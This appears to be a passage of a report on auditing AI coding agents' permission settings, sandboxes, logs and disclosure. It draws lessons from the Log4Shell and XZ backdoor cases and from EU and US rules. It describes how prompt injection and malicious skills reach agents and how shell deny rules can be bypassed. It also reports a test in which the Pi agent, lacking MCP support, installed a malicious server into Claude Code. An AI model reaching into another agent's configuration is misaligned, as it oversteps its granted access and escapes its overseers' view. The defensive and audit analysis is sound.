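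Hosted mode is harder to judge. Espressif says the chip is supposed to trust the computer it works for. But someone who removes malware from that computer might reasonably expect the problem to be over. CHERIoT's *Why the alleged ESP32 backdoor couldn't happen here* (2025) points out that untrusted code with access to the commands could rewrite the chip's stored software and install malware that persists. When Tarlogic corrected its announcement, it similarly said the commands could help someone hide a backdoor in the chip. Kovah's test therefore gives a clear answer only if people agree on the security model. Anthropic and Adversa AI had the same problem with the trust prompt because they disagreed about what a user accepts by trusting a folder.

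MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of general types of fault that can lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", covers any function that meets three conditions:

- The documentation doesn't describe it.
- It isn't part of the product's specification.
- Users and administrators have no obvious way to reach it.

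The class covers hidden functions regardless of the maker's intentions, including malicious code, hidden games and shortcuts that developers leave in to make support easier. MITRE groups them together because even a harmless hidden function gives attackers more code to work with. The class has two narrower subclasses. One covers malicious code embedded in a product. The other, *CWE-1242*, covers undocumented features in hardware, including "chicken bits", which are switches that can turn off security functions. MITRE strongly discourages manufacturers from shipping these switches, and advises them to disable any that remain and to document every interface.

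MITRE's *ICS Supply Chain*, a category for industrial systems, treats undocumented configurations as a risk whether or not an attacker could gain anything from them, because nobody outside the manufacturer clearly understands what the device is supposed to do "and only do".

It is therefore reasonable to call every undocumented function a weakness, and to call it a vulnerability only if it gives someone access they shouldn't have. A function that works as its maker intended usually gets no CVE, but the ESP32 commands received one, with a medium severity score of 6.8 and a note that an attacker would need physical access and high privileges.

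The marker that Thereallo found in Claude Code meets all three conditions for hidden functionality, although it gave nobody access to a user's machine. Most of the risky settings discussed so far are not hidden functionality. Anthropic documented `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Microsoft documented Copilot's auto-approve setting, so an auditor who looked only for undocumented functions would miss all of them.

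### Log4Shell and a feature few people knew they had

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use for logging, or recording what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look up data through JNDI, a standard Java system for finding information by name. The maintainers reviewed and accepted the code. The proposal, the code and the decision were all public.

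The feature was dangerous because Log4j also acted on lookup requests inside the messages it recorded. Programs often log text that strangers supply, such as a name typed into a form, so an attacker could submit text that made Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. This flaw, CVE-2021-44228, became known as Log4Shell and received the maximum severity score of 10.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the case and published its findings in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which gives this sequence:

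| Date | Event |
| :-- | :-- |
| 18 July 2013 | Log4j's maintainers accept the lookup feature |
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba reports the flaw to Apache |
| 1 December 2021 | Earliest known exploitation, apparently a test of the engineer's example |
| 9 December 2021 | The flaw becomes public before Apache has released a fix |
| 10 December 2021 | Apache releases version 2.15.0 |
| 14–28 December 2021 | Researchers disclose further flaws, which Apache fixes in 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 |

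The feature had been public for eight years, but the people who could have recognised the danger had not examined it closely enough. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the flaw. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found it, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one in 2013.

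### Why organisations couldn't find Log4j

Apache had no list of Log4j's users, which is normal for free software. Developers had built the library into thousands of other packages, and companies had unknowingly bought products containing those packages. A vulnerable copy could be several layers down in a program whose supplier didn't know about it either. Common scanning methods often missed such copies.

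The Board reported that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers to investigate. The cybersecurity agency CISA set up a public list of affected products, with contributions from outside researchers. Some organisations disconnected machines until they could update them. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act, but few were this prepared.

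The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. That finding is uncertain because no one collects complete figures on exploitation and many organisations don't track it.

One proposed remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components inside a program, ideally with their versions. With accurate SBOMs, a company could search for "Log4j" and see which of its products contain it. But the Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The SBOMs described components inconsistently and often left out versions, which made them hard to search automatically. The Board recommended better tools and asked the government to explore minimum transparency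 requirements for its software suppliers.

Coding agents could have an inventory too, listing the agent's version and every MCP server, hook and skill on a machine, so that a company could act quickly when one of them turned out to be unsafe. It would be hard to keep accurate where a project doesn't pin the versions of its MCP packages. An inventory of Claude Code's own components would not have revealed the flaw involving Yarn, because Yarn was a separate program already on the user's machine.

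Inventories of components also leave out settings, which can affect risk. A vulnerable version of Log4j was exposed to the attack only if it processed lookups in messages, so the risk depended on a setting as well as the version. Settings matter much more for coding agents.

### Safer defaults

Apache's first fix changed the default so that Log4j no longer processed lookups in messages unless someone turned them on. This protected people who had never heard of the feature, as long as they received the new version. A clearer manual would have helped them little, because many didn't know they had Log4j.

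Safe defaults are probably the remedy from older software that best suits coding agents, since most users of these agents don't study the settings either. Anthropic took a similar step when it stopped project files from turning on `bypassPermissions`. A person who opens a stranger's repository is now protected even without knowing that the mode exists. Visual Studio Code's rule that the agent must ask before editing sensitive files is another example.

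The safest default is less obvious for an agent than it was for Log4j. Few Log4j users needed lookups in their log messages, so turning them off disrupted few people. Anthropic defends auto mode as the default because people tire of approval prompts, but critics could see the change as making the default less strict. A vendor can also reverse a safe default as easily as it introduced it.

### The XZ Utils release that differed from its source

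XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had put a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Freund (2024) thought it probably allowed some form of unauthorised access.

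Freund, who noted that he was not a security researcher, had been investigating why logins on his test system were using too much processing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy of XZ distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but then found that the problem was in the XZ project's own releases.

Software projects like XZ keep their working code in a public repository and publish each finished version as a release archive, which Linux distributors often use to build their packages. Most of the malicious code was in the XZ repository, disguised as test data, but a part needed to activate it was only in the release archives. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) concluded that anyone who downloaded the release got the compromised code, even though a person looking through the repository would have seen nothing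 wrong.

Someone with access to the project had made these changes over several weeks. Freund thought this contributor was more likely to be involved than to have had their computer taken over by an outsider, because they had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors with other developers. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions, and those that had were mainly using them in test releases. The backdoor could have spread much further if it had not slowed logins.

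MITRE's main advice for hidden functionality is to verify a product's integrity before installing it. That normally means checking that a download matches what the publisher released. This would not have helped here, because the publisher's own release was compromised.

### What a reproducible build can prove

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare the result with the official download. If the two differ, the download contains something the source doesn't account for.

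For XZ, the useful check was whether the release archive matched the repository, because two people who built the program from the tampered archive could have got identical files, each containing the backdoor. This check still requires judgement, because release archives often contain harmless generated files that a repository leaves out.

This remedy would work well for coding agents with public source code, such as Codex. If OpenAI made every release reproducible, outsiders could confirm that the program people install comes from the code researchers have read. Only Anthropic could make this comparison for Claude Code, because its source is closed. Checking the contents of each package before release might also have caught the source map that exposed Claude Code's source in March 2026.

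A match proves that the program came from the source, but not that the source is safe. In the Amazon Q attack, for instance, AWS built its release from a repository that contained the attacker's code. Anthropic added the marker on purpose, so a faithful build would have included it too.

Source code still has to be reviewed, and reviewers miss flaws. CHERIoT, a project that develops secure software and hardware for small devices, notes that it is much easier to hide a deliberate flaw in source code than to find one. To show how hard even accidental bugs are to find, the project cites the 70 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) published for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in the first ten weeks of 2025.

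### What a model and its reading add

Once engineers had found the functions in the ESP32, Log4j and XZ, they could work out from the code what each would do. A coding agent's settings determine what it may do, but what it does also depends on the model and the text the model reads. The same allow rule can therefore be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can replace it without changing the program on the user's machine. Neither a reproducible build nor an inventory of local components would reveal the replacement.

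Of the older cases, Log4Shell is the closest to prompt injection. In both, a stranger supplies text that a program should treat as information but treats as an instruction. Apache could largely solve the problem by making Log4j stop interpreting messages, because logging works without that. A coding agent, however, has to interpret what it reads, since its context file contains instructions and the bug report a user gives it may contain them too. Vendors can train models to resist malicious instructions, and newer models do so far better than those of 2025, but vendors cannot simply stop models from interpreting text.

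A more promising approach is to limit what a program can access, whatever it tries to do. CHERIoT divides a device's software into compartments, and its build process lists everything each compartment can access. In the project's example, the network driver's compartment can use the network hardware, a small amount of memory and a few named functions in other compartments. It can't access the rest of the device's memory, and it doesn't have full access to permanent storage. A hidden command in the driver therefore couldn't rewrite the whole device, even if the driver's author was malicious. The CHERIoT project is promoting its own design, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that product.

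For a coding agent, the equivalent is a container or sandbox that limits the agent to a short list of files, network addresses and credentials. These limits apply to undocumented functions, fetched settings and misled models, provided the sandbox is sound and the agent can't change it. MCP servers and hooks must also run inside it.

The list will usually be longer for an agent than for a network driver. An agent has to edit a project's code and run its tests, and it often needs the internet to install packages. A sandbox that allows all this can protect the user's other files and passwords, but the agent can still put a harmful change into the project it is working on.

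## What an auditor can establish about an agent's settings

A sandbox can protect a machine even from settings nobody knows about, but someone still has to check whether it is on and what it allows. How much an auditor can find out depends on their access. A company's security team controls its own machines and can collect records from them. An outside evaluator testing an agent before release controls the test machine but not the vendor's servers. A regulator may be able to demand documents from the vendor but rarely sees the agent at work.

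### What a security team can enforce

For Claude Code, a security team's strongest tool is managed settings. An administrator can use them to disable `bypassPermissions` and `auto` modes, which then can't be selected even with a flag. Anthropic's *Managed settings* also describes locks that make Claude Code accept permission rules, hooks or MCP servers only from the administrator. If the policy is in force on a machine, the team can be fairly confident that nobody can start Claude Code there without approval prompts, and that malware running under an employee's account can't either.

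An auditor who sees only the names of these locks can easily overestimate the protection some of them give. `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` restricts Claude Code to the administrator's list of approved servers, but if the administrator never supplies a list, Claude Code loads every server that isn't explicitly blocked. Another lock, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, discards employees' own deny rules along with their allow rules, so an administrator has to copy any important ones into the policy.

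The team also has to check that Claude Code is using the policy. A company can deliver a policy from Anthropic's servers, through device management or as a file on each machine. If a machine has several policies, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the other sources without a warning. The `/status` command shows which source is in use and which ones were skipped, while `claude doctor` lists invalid entries that Claude Code dropped. These checks can reveal problems that an administrator would miss by opening the policy file. For example, if only administrators can read the file and no other policy applies, Claude Code starts without it.

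A policy file on an employee's computer doesn't cover everything the employee does with Claude, and an employee with administrator rights can edit it. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't use that file and need a policy from Anthropic's servers. Claude Tag sessions, which people can start from Slack, don't receive the server policy. Managed settings have no effect on other coding agents.

Companies can set the lowest and highest versions of Claude Code that may start. However, Claude Code ignores an invalid limit, and a session that is already open keeps running on its old version. Fixing the version also doesn't stop the model or the fetched feature flags from changing, so companies would have to restrict those separately.

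### What the logs can show

To investigate past sessions, a team needs logs. Claude Code can send activity records to a company's own log server, but someone has to turn this on beforehand. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes records that help with several common questions:

| Question | What Claude Code can record | What remains unknown |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Did a person approve this action? | Whether a user, a hook or the configuration decided | Which setting made the decision |
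| Did the permission mode change? | The old and new modes, usually with the cause | The mode of a session that never changed it |
| Which hooks were active? | Each hook's type and where someone defined it | Everything the hook's command did |
| Did an MCP server connect? | The connection's status and the level at which someone configured it | What the server did elsewhere on the machine |
| Did the machine have the right policy? | The sources of managed settings and, if enabled, a fingerprint of the policy | The user's and project's own settings |

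The first row is limited because the log gives the decision's source only as "config" when nobody was asked about an action. That label covers allow and deny rules, flags, the permission mode, approvals from earlier in the session and tools that never need approval. So an auditor can establish that Claude Code ran a command without asking, but may still have to reconstruct why.

Large companies can use the policy fingerprint to quickly find machines whose managed settings differ, because two machines with the same fingerprint have the same managed settings. Claude Code has supported the fingerprint since version 2.1.274.

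Codex handles the second row better. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex logs include the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session, so an auditor can identify a session that ran without prompts from beginning to end. In Claude Code, an auditor can't establish this from the record of mode changes alone.

By default, Claude Code leaves the text of prompts and shell commands out of these logs. A team can include it, but the log server will then store any passwords or customer data it contains. A repository's settings can't redirect the logs to a stranger, but they can turn them off by setting a variable, unless the company has set the same variable in managed settings or somewhere else that takes priority. An auditor could therefore have no logs from a session in a malicious repository, which is the session they most need to examine.

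### Why a deny rule is weaker than a sandbox

An auditor who finds a deny rule should not assume that it blocks every way of doing what it forbids. Anthropic warns that rules for shell commands match the text of the command. A rule against a program may not stop the agent from running it through another shell. A rule that stops the agent's file tools from reading a password file won't stop a Python script from opening it.

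A type of add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule would refuse, if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to a file or network address however the command is worded. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover MCP servers, which start separately, so a team that wants to restrict them too should put the whole agent inside a container or an outer sandbox.

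The team can test a sandbox directly by asking the agent to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. If the attempt fails, that is good evidence that the sandbox blocks that route on that machine. It doesn't show that other routes are closed, so the team should also examine the list of permitted files and addresses.

### A study of controls built into the harness

Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a July study, tested whether security controls still work when a company distributes them as part of a harness. He ran 23 tests on Claude Code and Codex with every action allowed, then repeated them after adding four controls:

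- an operating-system sandbox
- a scanner for malicious skills
- a rule against deleting files through the shell
- a filter meant to stop malicious text from reaching the model

He also tested Pi, an open-source harness, and SHarD, his own version of Pi. SHarD installs the first three controls with a single command. Each pass earned one point and each mixed result half a point.

| Harness | Without added controls | With controls | With controls, leaving out the text-filter tests |
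| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi, and SHarD with controls | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests designed for it. It also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack, so Gore left the filter out of SHarD. The other controls worked at least as well in SHarD as in the commercial agents.

The tests checked only whether each control worked at a basic level, so the scores are less impressive than they look. Part of the improvement also came from the scoring method. In the five tests with suspicious skills, an agent could get full marks only by using the scanner, and it got half marks if the model recognised the danger by reading the skill. Gore scored the tests this way because malicious text that reaches the model can still cause trouble later, but an agent without the scanner could not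 score well on these tests.

The file-deletion rule raised Claude Code's score on the two tests of tool restrictions from 50% to 100%, but Codex's stayed at 50%. Gore attributes this to differences between the products' permission systems. A company that uses both therefore can't test a policy in one and assume it works in the other.

Gore also saw an agent change another agent's settings. He had asked Pi, running without added controls, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers by itself, so it searched the computer, found Claude Code and installed the server there. An auditor who examined only Pi's configuration would have missed the change. A sandbox that kept Pi out of Claude Code's folder would have prevented it.

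### Why a test result applies only to one configuration

An outside evaluator can establish how a given version of an agent behaved on specific tasks under known settings. In Gore's results, changing the settings raised Claude Code's score by 26 percentage points, although the version, model and tests stayed the same. A report that gave only the version and model could therefore accurately quote either score.

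An auditor learns even less about a finished agent by testing only its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. It concludes that an agent's prompts, tools and surroundings also need to be safe.

The people in a test can affect the result too. Suppose an evaluator tests Claude Code in Manual mode and carefully rejects every dangerous command. The result would be of little use to someone whose sessions start in auto mode, or who approves almost every prompt. To repeat the test, another team would need at least the following information:

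| Item | What the report should record | What an outside evaluator can obtain |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Version | The exact program and a fingerprint of its file, plus the versions of MCP servers and other add-ons | All of it, for software on the test machine |
| Flags | The full start command and relevant environment variables, without secrets | All of it |
| Settings files | Every managed, user, local and project file, and any errors when the program loaded them | All files on the machine, but perhaps not policies held elsewhere |
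| Permission mode | The starting mode, every change, and how testers answered approval prompts | All of it, with suitable logs |
| Remote switches | Their values, or whether the program fetched them, with the date and type of account | For Claude Code, usually only the date, the account and whether the fetch was on |
| Model | The exact name, the effort level, any change during the session, and the model that checks actions in auto mode | The names the program reports, without proof of what ran on the vendor's servers |
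| Surroundings | The operating system, sandbox, network access, credentials and exact copy of the test project | All of it |

Gore's report lists the versions of the agents, models and sandbox, describes the test computer and identifies exact copies of the outside code. He also reset the agents between tests. This is a good basis for repeating the work, but an identical setup may still produce different results. In one SHarD test, the agent noticed that it had a skill scanner, became more cautious and identified an attack before reading the malicious text. It never did this again in similar tests. Evaluators should therefore report how many times they ran each test and how often the agent failed.

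Turning off the flag fetch makes a test easier to repeat but less like ordinary use, so testing both ways and reporting the difference would be sensible.

Complete records also help with functions discovered later. Claude Code can save the full requests it sends to the model, including the system prompt. If someone finds another hidden marker, an evaluator with these files could check whether it appeared in past tests. A recording made by a separate program on the network would be better evidence because it wouldn't rely on Claude Code's own logging.

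An evaluator can also inspect the program itself, as Thereallo and Schmalbach did with the marker, but must repeat the work for each new release. Public source code would make inspection easier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only seven of 30 prominent agents had an open-source framework or harness.

### What vendors disclose in practice

The Index is the broadest recent survey of what companies publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

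Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Codex was one of three agents with documented third-party testing, along with the Claude and ChatGPT assistants. The researchers found no information about such testing for 23 agents. Only four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself.

These figures measure disclosure, so they don't show that Claude Code is safer than an agent with empty entries. The researchers didn't test the products. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some companies with empty entries may therefore have done the work without publishing it.

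The Index is also too general for an audit of settings. It found that command-line agents for developers asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, but less than eight months after the Index's cutoff date, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The Index leaves out GitHub Copilot because it covers only agents that can do general-purpose work.

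Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to set requirements. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check AI companies' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

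With confidential access, an auditor could see the flag values that Anthropic sends to different accounts, which outside evaluators cannot do alone. A limited audit would establish those values only for the period it covered. To detect a later change in the default permission mode, the auditor would need continuing access or a reliable record of changes.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

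The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. It probably applies to coding agents that people install on their computers. The Act also covers remote processing by the manufacturer if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. That could include the servers that provide an agent's feature flags, since some Claude Code functions don't work without them.

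The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
| :-- | :-- |
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure defaults and documentation |

The reporting duties therefore already apply, including to products that were on sale before 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must send all three to a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and must also inform affected users.

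Under these duties, the tampered release of Amazon Q would probably have required a report if it had happened after September 2026, because severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product. The Claude Code flaws that Check Point found would not have triggered the 24-hour deadline without evidence that someone had exploited them. The rules on exploited vulnerabilities would not have required Anthropic to report Claude Code's marker, because it was an intentional function that gave nobody access to a machine.

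From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration" unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The Act doesn't specify what this means for a coding agent. A regulator might consider Manual mode safer because a person approves most actions. Anthropic could cite its own experiment, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. To decide which mode is safer, the regulator would need error rates for the current version in realistic use, and the vendor holds most of that evidence.

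Manufacturers will also have to give users instructions for secure use and describe foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. They must prepare technical documentation that authorities can request, including an inventory of at least the product's main software components. Products must be able to record relevant internal activity, and users must be able to opt out. These rules should make audits easier, but they don't clearly require a public list of every flag or a history of remote switches.

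National authorities will be able to order companies to correct unsafe products or withdraw them from sale. Companies that break the main security rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators cannot use the Act to challenge an agent's default permission mode until December 2027.

### What the US commitment covers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a White House accord in September 2026, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each must also form an internal team by then. The team and the auditor will both monitor the safety of the company's AI models.

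The companies also have to set minimum standards for internal safety controls by the end of January 2027, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). They have promised a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the January deadlines include reviews by company boards.

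As reported, none of these commitments mentions permission modes, default settings or product documentation. An auditor could reasonably treat an agent's harness as part of model safety, but a company could also meet the deadline with an audit that covers only the model. Such an audit would leave out every setting discussed in the earlier cases, because they all belonged to the harness. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, so the accord doesn't cover GitHub Copilot or Amazon Q.

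The commitment is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal reports no penalties for missing a deadline. An earlier US order, from June, lets companies give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the agencies cannot block a release.

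A US official therefore could not learn from the accord's published deadlines which remote switches were on for a particular customer. The official could ask the vendor, or read a report from the vendor's auditor if the vendor chose to share one.

### Why vendors don't disclose everything

Vendors have a good reason to keep some safeguards secret, as Anthropic did with its marker, because publishing an abuse-detection system's exact rules may help people evade it. This is a weaker reason to hide the system's existence or what information it collects. Anthropic lets users print the default rules that auto mode uses to judge actions, so it doesn't treat secrecy as necessary for every safeguard.

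A complete list of build-time flags could also expose trade secrets with every release, as the source leak did when it revealed unfinished products such as KAIROS. But customers don't need to know about code that Anthropic has removed from their copy. They mainly need to know which functions can run and who can turn them on. OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, so at least one major competitor thinks it can disclose its harness and still sell its product.

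A vendor could show the most sensitive details only to an auditor who agreed to keep them confidential. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgement, which is harder if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as the six companies in the US accord will. A useful public report would therefore at least list the products, versions and settings the auditor examined.

Disclosure is also difficult because vendors may release several versions in a week and change remote switches between them. If an outsider had to approve every change first, an urgent security fix could take longer to reach users.

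Much of the disclosure could be automatic. If Claude Code listed its fetched flags as Codex lists its local ones, Anthropic could also save each change with its date. Evaluators could use that history to explain an old test result even if Anthropic published it a few weeks late to avoid delaying a release.
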